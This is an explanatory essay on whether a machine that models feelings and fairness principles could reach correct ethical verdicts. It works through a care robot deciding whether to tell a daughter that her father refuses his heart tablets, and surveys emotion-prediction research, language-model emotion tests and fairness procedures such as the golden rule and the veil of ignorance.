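# Whether a machine that models feelings and fairness could reach correct ethical verdicts, and what critics say it lacks

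## The proposal and what would count as success

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that make moral decisions for themselves. Its early projects, in the 2000s, relied on hand-written rules or small neural networks; most current work is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. All of this work raises the question of whether such a machine could reach correct *verdicts*, meaning judgments about what someone may, must or must not do in a particular case. According to one ambitious proposal, it could if it were able to work out what everyone in the case feels, apply principles of fairness and reciprocity (roughly, asking of others only what one would accept in their place), and take in all the facts.

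As an argument, the proposal runs like this:

1. The right verdict in a case depends only on the facts, on how the people affected feel or would feel, and on what principles of fairness and reciprocity require.
2. A machine could establish the facts, model the feelings and apply the principles.
3. If a verdict depends only on things a machine can handle, the machine can get from those things to the verdict.
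4. So a machine could derive the right verdict.

The argument needs premise 3, which is easy to leave out because the word "derive" seems to cover it. An answer can depend only on certain inputs even if no method can derive it from them. For example, whether a computer program will ever stop running depends only on the program and its data, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can settle the question for every program. Morality might be like that, or it might be much easier, and the argument works only if it is easier.

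James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, came close to stating the whole proposal in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). He argued that what matters is whether a robot gets all the information it needs and handles it acceptably. The robot could infer what people feel, without having feelings itself, by using a theory of human needs and a list of behavioural signs to watch for. Moor also argued that it would not need an algorithm that settles every case, since people act ethically without one and a robot could do something similar. He compared the robot to chess programs, which play well without consciousness. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, make the same point with the board game Go, at which programs became experts even though people struggle to write down a method for expert play.

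The games are good evidence that a machine can do hard things without consciousness or a complete rulebook. They are a weaker reason to expect success in ethics, because a game has an agreed result, which anyone who knows the rules can see by looking at the board.

Moor's own biggest worry was that the computers of the time mostly lacked common sense. That worry is now dated. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) says that until recently most people expected moral understanding in a machine to require a hand-coded moral theory, values learned from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of a moral upbringing. Language models then went, in the paper's phrase, from 0 to "something close to 1", and researchers now argue about the errors that remain.

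### The father, the daughter and the robot

This report uses one case throughout. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, imagines a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine, but the patient refuses. Graff says that whether the robot should alert his family "depends" on details such as whether the patient seems capable of rational decisions and whether the family is overbearing. A verdict needs those details, so this report assumes the following.

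A man of eighty-two lives alone with a care robot. This morning he refuses his heart tablet, as he did yesterday, and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. His mind is clear, though he sometimes loses track of what day it is. He can explain what the tablet is for and what may happen without it. He refuses it because it makes him dizzy, and he is more afraid of falling than of heart trouble. His doctor thinks that a few missed doses do little harm, but that after about a week the danger to his life becomes serious.

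Two years ago, after a fall, his daughter talked him into a nursing home he did not want. He came home after three months, and they hardly spoke for most of a year. They have since made up. She rings every evening, she worries, and she would feel deceived if she found out that the robot had kept this from her. She also pays for the robot. Father and daughter agreed that it would remind him about his tablets, keep a record of them, and call her if he was in danger. Neither said what counts as danger, or whether he could ask it to keep something private.

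### Four things to want from the robot

People who argue about moral machines often want different things from them. Some may want a correct verdict, such as that the robot may keep quiet today but must call the doctor if the man is still refusing on the fifth day. They may also want the robot to reach that verdict for the right reasons. A robot that keeps quiet because the man is clear-headed and the danger is still small differs from one that obeys whoever spoke last, even though both would behave the same way this morning. They may want the robot to act on its verdict, by keeping quiet and then making the call when it is due. And they may want someone to be responsible, so that if the man dies on the fourth day, somebody has to answer to the daughter and others for his death.

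The argument above promises only the verdict. A machine that printed verdicts on slips of paper and did nothing else would satisfy it.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of how researchers test the moral abilities of language models, reports that models understand moral concepts much better than they follow them, and that a model's grasp of these concepts does not predict whether its behaviour conforms to them. Moor separated a robot's competence from the question of whether anyone should let it decide. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself. Moor also suggested that people could hold a robot causally responsible for what it did and then repair it. The repair would make another failure less likely, but the daughter would still have nobody to blame for this one.

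Moor also sorted machines into four kinds, and his classification is still the usual starting point. Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well it fits the European Union's AI Act. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design, like a tablet dispenser that will not release two doses at once or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethical information in a situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adults are the standard example,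 so the father and the daughter both qualify.

The proposal calls for an explicit agent. A full one would be needed only if correct verdicts turned out to require consciousness or the other features of full agency. A machine counts as an explicit agent if it uses ethical categories, even if it uses them badly. Formosa and Ryan describe a driverless car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, when it must hit someone, swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises total happiness. It would already be an explicit agent, they say, though a crude and narrow one, and engineers could probably build it.

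Graff's term is closer to what the proposal needs, because it is about results. A *functionally moral system* is one that is not a full moral agent but that reliably does the right thing in some range of situations. Doing the right thing means choosing one of the morally acceptable options where some of the options are acceptable and others are not. So there need not be a single best answer about the tablet. The range can be narrow, such as how one hospital shares out its equipment, in which case Graff calls the system weak, or it can be as wide as the range of a full moral agent, in which case the system is strong. (Graff doubts that foreseeable technology can produce a strong one, on the ground that moral judgement resists being written down as rules and that learning it from examples takes a shared human life.)

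Graff argues that "reliably" in that definition requires more than a good record, because the system's programming may have matched what morality required only by luck. A reliable system would also have done the right thing in situations that never arose.

Researchers now distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever means, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms to linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for its use on a given occasion. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026) brought the terms to language models to propose better tests. Some writers reserve "moral competence"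 for agents that also have motivation, concern for others and responsibility for what they do. This report uses the weaker sense because the stronger one would settle several disputes by definition.

In principle, one can tell competence from performance by changing details of the case. Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, illustrated the idea in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Similarly, a competent robot's verdict ought to change if the father is badly confused, but not if the episode moves from Monday to Tuesday or the kitchen is painted another colour. The robot that obeys whoever spoke last fails this test, because its answer stays the same when the father no longer understands what he is refusing.

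### What would make the verdict correct

All of this assumes that someone can say which verdicts are right. Graff sets that problem aside and assumes shared intuitions, but anyone testing the machine has to address it, because they need a standard to mark its answers against.

The easiest standard to apply is agreement with the public. Researchers would describe the father's refusal to a few thousand people and count the machine right when it sides with most of them. The best-known data of this sort come from the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object that such data describe what people say they would do, from which nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. A high score would show that the machine can predict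 opinion, which is useful to know about a care robot that has to live with people who hold those opinions. It would not show that the machine's verdicts are correct, because majorities have approved of terrible things.

Snoswell and colleagues, citing work by Christian List and Philip Pettit, also warn that the combined judgements of a population can be inconsistent. Suppose three neighbours all agree that the robot should keep the secret if and only if the father is clear-headed and the danger is small.

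| | Is he clear-headed? | Is the danger small? | Keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second neighbour | Yes | No | No |
| Third neighbour | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each neighbour's answers are consistent, yet a majority accepts each condition for keeping the secret and a majority votes against keeping it. A machine that copied the majority on every question would therefore contradict itself, and someone has to decide, for reasons other than the votes, which answer to drop.

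Testing a machine's agreement with experts avoids the worst popular errors. It works best where the experts agree, and Formosa and Ryan think they broadly do in medicine and the laws of war. A high score there would show that the machine matches trained judgement in that field. Elsewhere, experts disagree according to the ethical theories they hold. LaCroix and Luccioni use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, killing one person instead. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Followers of Kant, who forbid using a person merely as a means, would not. Philosophers built such puzzles to expose this disagreement. "Moral dilemmas have no right answer, by design", as LaCroix and Luccioni put it, so a test made of them has no correct answers to score against. Moor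 thought that asking a robot to justify its decisions would be more convincing than counting its agreements with humans, because humans disagree so much. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues take a similar approach in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), scoring separate steps such as spotting the relevant features, weighing them, and noticing that information is missing.

A more demanding standard is that the machine's verdicts survive reflection. In the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, one moves back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases, revising each in light of the other until they fit. Phil Badger, a teacher in Sheffield, ran something like this as a classroom game. In *The Morality Machine* (2014), he imagines a computer that can answer any moral dilemma. He had his students write its program as a ranked list of principles and then apply the list to hard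 cases. They could reorder the list in light of what they learned, but they couldn't rewrite it for each case to suit themselves, which was their most common request. Badger calls the result "mayhem". Most of the students eventually accepted a list that put respect for people's deepest commitments first, reducing suffering second and promoting autonomy third, although some then balked at what it implied about the trolley problem.

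A machine that passed this kind of test would have shown that its verdicts are consistent and don't change under pressure. One attraction of the test is that nobody has to supply the answers in advance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by similar structural conditions, with no human baseline. The weakness is that a consistent set of views can still be bad, and two careful people may settle on different views. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that a computational project built on reflective equilibrium goes wrong if it skips the analysis of its basic moral concepts. A more ambitious version of the standard appeals to an ideal observer, an imagined judge with all the facts, full imagination and no partiality.

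The last standard is truth independent of opinion. If there are moral facts, a verdict is correct when it matches them, whatever the public, the experts or the most reflective person alive may think. Many people have this standard in mind when they ask whether a machine could get ethics right. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that any benchmark for ethics rests on the unstated assumption that such facts exist and that we have access to them. Many philosophers reject that assumption. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and so are neither true nor false, and others that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible.

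That conclusion is too strong. It does follow that no test can certify a machine against moral truth directly, since any answer key has to come from people's opinions, expertise or reflection. But a test may need much less than a full answer key. Badger, who doubts that the moral conversation has a final answer, still thinks some answers are clearly better than others, and Formosa and Ryan note that every plausible theory condemns killing people purely for fun. Snoswell and colleagues build on this sort of agreement. They would ask whether a machine's verdicts fall within the range that reasonable people accept, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable ones. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 52 scored models against some reference standard and only 10 looked at whether the verdicts were reasonable.

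Graff's definition also allows for a range, since it requires only that the machine choose one of the acceptable options. Few people would defend a robot that promised the father to keep quiet and then secretly rang his daughter when he was in no immediate danger, or one that said nothing to anyone for a month. Between those extremes, the robot has several acceptable options, such as telling him now that it will call the doctor on the fifth day or pressing him to ring his daughter himself, and reasonable people could disagree about which is best.

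## Working out what the people involved feel

Before it can weigh anything, the robot has to predict how the father and the daughter would each feel if it rang her and if it kept quiet. Many attempts to build such a predictor start from appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions come from how they evaluate their situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Richard Lazarus for this view. The evaluations, which psychologists call *appraisals*, cover such things as whether the person got what they wanted, who caused the event and whether on purpose, and how likely it had seemed.

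Suppose the robot calls the daughter this morning. Her father had asked it not to and didn't expect it to, and the robot called deliberately, so appraisal theory predicts that he will be angry. His daughter wanted to know, so she will probably be grateful for the call and worried about him. Their feelings about the same call differ because they wanted and expected different things.

Wants and expectations are hard to work out because the robot cannot observe them. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists also haven't agreed on which appraisals matter. But the robot can observe people's choices, which are evidence of what they want. *Inverse planning* infers a person's beliefs and preferences from their actions by assuming that they chose roughly rationally.

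### From one choice to twenty emotions

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, combined inverse planning and appraisal theory in one model. They applied it to "Split or Steal", a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players, Arthur and Bella, each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They can talk before they choose, and in the example both promise to split.

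A player who cared only about money would always steal, yet real contestants split about half the time. The model therefore gives Arthur three preferences. He wants money (with weight $w_M$), he dislikes coming out ahead of Bella ($w_A$), and he dislikes ending up behind her ($w_B$). Each weight lies between 0 and 1. The expected utility of his choice $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{b} p(b)\,\big[\,w_M\,v(\text{money} - m) - w_A\,v(\text{ahead}) - w_B\,v(\text{behind})\,\big]$$

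Here $b$ is Bella's choice and $p(b)$ is how likely Arthur thinks it is. The term $m$ is what he expected to win before he learned the size of the pot, so a prize below $m$ counts as a loss. The function $v$ is a kind of logarithm, which makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before.

Arthur also plays in front of an audience, so the model adds what he expects people to conclude about him:

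$$EU_{\text{public}}(a) = EU(a) - r_M\,v(\hat{w}_M\,\text{pot}) + r_A\,v(\hat{w}_A\,\text{pot}) + r_B\,v(\hat{w}_B\,\text{pot})$$

Each $\hat{w}$ is the weight a rational onlooker would attribute to Arthur after seeing him choose $a$, and each $r$ is how much he cares about that impression. The signs reflect an assumption that players would rather not look greedy and would like people to think they mind unfairness, including unfairness to themselves. Arthur then chooses $a$ with probability $P(a) \propto e^{\lambda EU_{\text{public}}(a)}$. He usually takes the option with the higher utility, and does so more reliably as $\lambda$ increases.

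So far this predicts a choice from preferences and beliefs. Inverse planning runs it backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w, r, p \mid a) \propto P(a \mid w, r, p)\,P(w, r, p)$$

In words, a set of preferences and beliefs becomes more plausible the more likely it made the choice that Arthur actually made.

This small example uses invented numbers and leaves out reputation, the logarithm and $m$. The pot is 100,000 dollars, counted in thousands. At the start, Arthur is equally likely to be either of two men, both of whom think there is a 70% chance that Bella will split.

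| | Grasping Arthur | Fair-minded Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on money | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dislike of coming out ahead | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dislike of ending up behind | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of splitting | 22 | 15 |
| Expected utility of stealing | 49 | 7 |
| Chance that he splits (with $\lambda$ = 0.1) | 6% | 69% |

Arthur splits. A fair-minded man would do that far more often than a grasping one, so the probability that Arthur is fair-minded rises from 50% to about 92%.

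Next, Bella reveals her choice and the model computes Arthur's appraisals of the result. It compares what he got with what he expected, with what he would have got if Bella had chosen differently, and with what he would have got if he had chosen differently himself. If both split, the fair-minded Arthur gets 30 units of utility from his half of the money, when he had expected 21 on average. He would have been 50 units worse off if Bella had stolen. If he had stolen himself, he would have ended up with only 10 units, because taking everything from her would have bothered him, so he has nothing to regret. The grasping Arthur gets 40 units from splitting but would have got 70 from stealing, so he regrets his choice even though he won the same amount of money.

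If Bella stole, the fair-minded Arthur has missed out on the money he hoped for and has less than she does, and he knows she could have prevented both. The full model gives the comparison with Bella's other choice more weight the more likely Arthur had thought that choice was.

The last step turns 19 appraisals of this sort into 20 emotions, from devastation and envy to relief and joy. Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 people a series of games and asked how strongly the player would feel each emotion. They then fitted weights linking the appraisals to the answers, rather than writing definitions of the emotions, and used a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. The resulting weights make sense. Gratitude, for instance, rises when a player wins more than he expected, and when his opponent could have taken advantage of him but didn't.

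They then tested the model against the predictions of another 1,512 people, who saw 20 particular players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". They also tested two simplified versions, one that ignored what Arthur's choice revealed about him and one that assumed he cared only about money. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human observers.

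| | Overall agreement | Agreement on how individual players differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

Preferences about money therefore do not fully explain what people predict. Observers expected players who split the pot to be about as happy as players who stole all of it, although those who stole had twice as much money. The money-only version could not reproduce this, and it largely failed to match observers' predictions of envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. The second column matters more for a care robot, which has to deal with one particular man. Even the full model did only moderately well there, partly because observers disagreed about how each player would differ from the average.

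All of these scores compare the model's predictions with the judgments of people watching the game. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether Arthur would really feel what the observers predicted. They were modelling people's intuitive theory of emotion, which is accurate in some settings and systematically wrong in others. The descriptions of the players worked by evoking stereotypes. Observers thought the software engineer would mind being cheated more than a city councillor would, and the model predicted the same. A robot built the same way might match what most people expect of a man of eighty-two, perhaps that he is stubborn or muddled, and be wrong about this particular man.

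Houlihan and colleagues cite earlier work on emotions that people actually reported. A simple classifier received human ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real events and had to pick the emotion each person had named from 14 choices. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Appraisals therefore carry a lot of information about real feelings, but predictions based on them are often wrong even when people supply the appraisals.

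The game is also much simpler than a family. Two choices and the size of the pot describe it completely, and its designers could list in advance what a player might care about. The father's refusal fits several motives. He might be afraid of falling, tired of living, or enjoying a decision that nobody else gets to make. His request for secrecy adds evidence, since a man who fears another nursing home would care very much whether his daughter knows, and one who has given up might not. But inverse planning can only choose among the motives someone has put into the model. If nobody thought of the nursing home, the model will attribute his secrecy to another motive.

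It also leaves out the most important feelings in the case. Houlihan and colleagues modelled emotions about outcomes that had already happened and excluded hope and fear, which concern the future. But the father refuses the tablet because he is afraid of falling, and his daughter rings every evening because she worries.

Unlike someone watching a game show, the robot can ask him how he feels, and he has already told it about the dizziness. People don't always know or admit what they feel, but his own account is better evidence than his age.

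### What language models can do

Language models can read an ordinary description of a family and don't need a list of motives written in advance. In 2023 Houlihan and colleagues thought that such models still lacked the causal reasoning that children develop. The evidence since then is much more favourable.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five tests that psychologists use to measure people's knowledge of emotions. The models, which included ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of the tests.

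| What the test asks | Where the correct answers come from | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone in a short story most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone is feeling | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| What would most help someone who is upset | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| How to handle one's own feelings at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
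| How to handle a colleague's feelings | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Complete question lists for three of the tests are public, so the models may have been trained on them. That probably doesn't explain the models' lead, because it was at least as large on the two workplace tests, and at least one of those is under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which people found about as hard as the originals on average.

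The results show that the models have learned what psychologists know about typical reactions, but they are weaker evidence that the models can work out what a particular person feels. When the correct answer comes from appraisal theory, a high score shows agreement with that theory. Alfonso is fictional, so no one can check the answer by asking him what he felt. The human scores come mostly from students and online workers, so they don't measure how well people read someone they have known for years. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that their stories are tidier than real life, where people leave things out and contradict themselves, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland.

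Models did less well on a harder test. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 new questions in English and Chinese. Scores for predicting an emotion ranged from 32% to 57%. The models were weakest on hidden emotions. None got more than 38% of those questions right in English, although GPT-5 reached 58% in Chinese. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature but suggests no improvements, and she replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models said that she felt aggrieved, but the intended answer was that she was annoyed with him and holding it back.

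A care robot would face this kind of case often, since a man who is afraid of being sent away has good reason to sound cheerful. Lv and colleagues also found that most models overestimated how serious a crisis was when the signals conflicted. Several of them gave a raised risk rating to someone who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. A robot that did the same would call the daughter too often. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

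Researchers have also begun to check whether the models reach their predictions through appraisals, a narrower version of the moral competence question. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the appraisals in a situation and compared the resulting shifts in the models' emotion predictions with the shifts in human judgements. Most models' predictions shifted as appraisal theory expects when the changes concerned whether an event mattered to the person and whether it helped or hindered their goals. But a model could predict emotions well without reasoning well about appraisals, and the models were less consistent about positive emotions than negative ones.

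In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion to get 171 directions, or "emotion vectors". The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, which are also the main dimensions in psychologists' maps of human emotion. The correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity.

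That layout is not very surprising, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge, because simpler programs trained on text would probably show something similar. Their experiments with two characters are more useful here. When a text gave two people different emotions and later mentioned the first person again, that person's emotion became active and the other's stayed low. So the model can keep the father's feelings apart from the daughter's. However, it did not seem to keep a constant record of anyone's feelings, and apparently retrieved them from the earlier text when needed.

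van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the same pleasantness dimension in two small open models, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found a similar structure across eight datasets in five languages. It looks like something that language models commonly learn, and not a quirk of Claude.

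One test on Claude suggests that these vectors don't always track what a person feels. In the test, a user writes that he feels great because he has taken some Tylenol and his pain has gone. When the dose in the message rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the man isn't terrified. The vector was responding to the danger he is in, which is useful to a care robot but different from his state of mind.

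Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that strengthening or weakening emotion vectors changes what the model chooses, so an emotional description of a case might sway a verdict as well as inform it. They stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything. Whether it would need to feel anything to reach correct verdicts is a separate dispute.

### Sounding as if one understands

People often cite a different kind of result as evidence that machines understand feelings, which is that patients and clinicians find machines' replies more empathetic than doctors'. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and could combine the empathy ratings from four. The AI replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60), a large difference. In one of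 the ten studies, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The comparison favours the machines more than it appears to. In that study, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. All ten studies dealt with written text, none was a randomised trial, and the results varied a lot. One found no difference between ChatGPT and specialists in bowel disease, though ChatGPT did worse on excerpts from back-and-forth consultations.

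Ratings of empathy also vary with who people think is writing. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) showed 43 Swedish mental health clinicians answers to readers' letters, some by newspaper experts and some by a chatbot based on GPT-4, without telling them which were which. On a five-point scale for emotional empathy, the chatbot's answers averaged 3.45 and the experts' 3.05. The clinicians could not tell the two apart, but answers they believed came from an expert averaged 4.12, against 2.42 for those they attributed to AI. The belief may have raised the rating, or the clinicians may have assumed that any answer they liked came from a person.

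Either way, these ratings measure how a reply comes across to its reader. Lv and colleagues found that a model can do poorly at this even when it reads people correctly. GPT-5 was among the best of their nine models at identifying emotions but among the worst in open conversation, where it tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then list several solutions. The argument about verdicts depends on identifying emotions. The robot needs to know that the father is frightened, but it doesn't need to be tactful when it tells him so.

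### Which feelings are warranted

Suppose the robot correctly predicts that the father would be angry and frightened if it rang his daughter, and that she would feel deceived if it kept quiet and she found out later. It still has to decide how much each feeling should count, which partly depends on whether the feeling is warranted.

Whether fear is warranted depends mostly on the facts. There must be a real danger, and the fear must be roughly in proportion to it. The tablet makes the father dizzy and he has had a bad fall before, while a few missed doses do little harm, so this week it is reasonable for him to fear a fall more than heart trouble. By the eighth day the risk to his heart is serious, and if he is still more afraid of falling, his fear may no longer match the danger. A machine with good medical information could work that out. The man with the Tylenol, by contrast, feels no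 fear but ought to.

Resentment is harder to assess. To resent someone is, roughly, to feel that they have wronged you, so resentment is warranted only if they have. The daughter would feel deceived by the robot's silence, but she would be right only if the robot owed her the information, and the family's agreement left that open. If it didn't owe her the information, her hurt would still be a reason to treat her kindly, but it wouldn't show that the robot did anything wrong.

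This makes the proposal's reasoning circular. The robot is supposed to use her feelings to help decide whether keeping quiet is wrong, but it can't tell how much her resentment should count until it knows whether keeping quiet is wrong.

The machine could avoid the circle by taking every feeling at face value and adding up their strengths, but then its verdict would favour whoever is more easily upset. A daughter who flew into a rage over any secret would have a stronger claim to be told than one who took secrets calmly, even if their fathers were in the same danger.

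The father's feelings about the nursing home raise the same difficulty. If his daughter bullied him into going, it makes sense for him to keep quiet about his health now. If she was frightened after his fall and did the best she could, he may be holding a grudge she doesn't deserve. His resentment could be equally strong either way, so a perfect predictor of feelings would give the same reading in both cases.

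Contentment can also mislead. Suppose he had never come home, and after a few years had stopped expecting to and no longer minded. A model like that of Houlihan and colleagues would predict very little disappointment, and would probably be right. In the model, disappointment depends on the gap between what someone got and what he expected, and on the better outcomes he had thought possible. If Arthur was certain from the start that Bella would steal, neither factor adds any disappointment when she does, even though he has still lost the money.

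Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances *adaptive preferences*, and they disagree about how much these should count. One could argue that the old man's contentment shows only how thoroughly he gave up, and doesn't justify keeping him there. Someone who accepts the same account of what he feels could answer that he has made his peace, and that it is arrogant for anyone else to tell him it doesn't count.

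A defender of the proposal might suggest training the machine to predict which feelings are warranted, using people's judgements about who had a right to be angry. The machine would probably become good at predicting which feelings people consider warranted, but the majority can be as wrong about who deserves an apology as about anything else.

The better defence is that the proposal combines feelings with principles of fairness and reciprocity, which could separate justified complaints from unjustified ones. That seems right, but the principles would then have to establish what the daughter was entitled to be told before they could balance her feelings against her father's.

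## Turning fairness and reciprocity into a procedure

The father would feel wronged if the robot rang his daughter, and she would feel wronged if it didn't. For the robot to settle this by a principle of fairness, someone has to specify what information goes in, what the machine computes and what kind of answer comes out. The main candidate principles are the golden rule, the question "what if everyone did that?", choice behind a veil of ignorance, and agreement among the people affected.

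### The golden rule

Under the golden rule, people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. As a procedure, it takes an action and the person it affects as inputs, and the action passes if the agent would accept it in that person's place.

*The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021) proposes a simple version using ALBERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. To judge the sentence "the man murdered the security officer", Izzidien and Stillwell had ALBERT fill in the missing word in a sentence saying that a man would ___ like to be murdered. It filled in "not", so the act counts as unfair. The method needs no list of forbidden acts, but it has trouble with "the police arrested the hacker", because hackers don't want to be arrested either. To solve this, they asked whether a hacker would be happy being hacked,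 and ALBERT filled in "never". This works only because they already knew that the arrest was a response to a wrong.

The best-known objection to the golden rule is George Bernard Shaw's, that other people's tastes may differ from one's own. Suppose the daughter had to decide whether to tell a neighbour's family that he had stopped taking his tablets. She would want her own family to know, so under the golden rule she should tell them, even if the neighbour values his privacy as much as her father does. Izzidien and Stillwell reply that everyone wants others to take their tastes into account, so the rule, properly understood, requires taking other people's tastes into account too.

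In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, Cox (2015) proposes replacing the golden rule with a "rainbow rule" of treating others as they would want to be treated. Cox adds that people are often wrong about what others want, so it is usually best to ask them.

That is good advice when one person is acting on another. But the robot's choice affects two people who want opposite things, so it cannot treat both as they wish. It also can't ask the daughter whether she would want to know that her father is refusing his tablets, because asking would reveal it.

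### What if everyone did that?

*Universalization* tests an action by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. If things would go well, the action is allowed. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) links the test to fairness because it catches people who claim a privilege they couldn't grant to everybody. The inputs are a description of the action, an estimate of how many people would want to do it, and a model of what would happen if they all did. The output is a permission or a prohibition that applies to everyone.

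Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, found that adults and children reason this way about new situations. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of such research, describes one of their problems, in which someone wants to fish in a lake with a new kind of hook. If a few people use the hook, they benefit and the lake is fine, but if too many do, the fish population collapses. One person using the hook does no harm, and no existing rule forbids it. Universalization can still explain why using it might be wrong, depending on how many others would want to use it too.

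A machine could apply the same test to care robots. If every robot told the family each time a patient refused medication, patients would soon learn to hide their tablets, and the robots would have nothing to report. If every robot instead kept refusals secret for as long as the patient liked, some patients would die and families would stop trusting the robots. This supports a compromise, such as a robot that keeps a secret for a few days and tells the patient about the limit in advance.

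But the answer depends heavily on how one describes the action. "Keeping secrets from families" might go badly as a general practice, while "keeping a clear-headed man's secret for four days while the danger is small" might go well. If the description is detailed enough, almost any action would pass, because nobody else would ever be in a position to do it. The test also needs a standard for what counts as going well. If patients have more privacy and their families worry more, some people are better off and others are worse off, so the father's conflict with his daughter recurs as a conflict between patients and families in general.

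### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to choose between such worlds. People choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will occupy in it, so they cannot favour themselves. As a procedure, this takes a set of possible principles and how each would treat people in every position. It then hides which position belongs to the chooser and returns the principle a self-interested chooser would pick.

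*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI, following a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Choosing principles this way, rather than collecting verdicts on thousands of separate cases, has the advantage that the public can understand and debate the principles. For the care robot, people would choose a policy on secrets without knowing whether they would be the patient or the worried relative.

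The veil does not settle how they should choose. Rawls thought that they would have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in each position, so they would make the worst position as good as possible. Hence his principle, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, that social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil but argued that people behind it should treat every position as equally likely and maximise the average. With a fixed number of people, that is the same as maximising the total. A programmer would therefore have to decide between Rawls and Harsanyi before the machine had anything to compute. (Rawls also meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, and a robot's discretion about tablets is a long way from those.)

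### Agreement and the Nash product

*Contractualism* is the view that the right action is determined by what the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. A machine following this view takes in the possible arrangements and how much each person would gain from each one, compared with having no agreement. It then computes which arrangement the parties would settle on.

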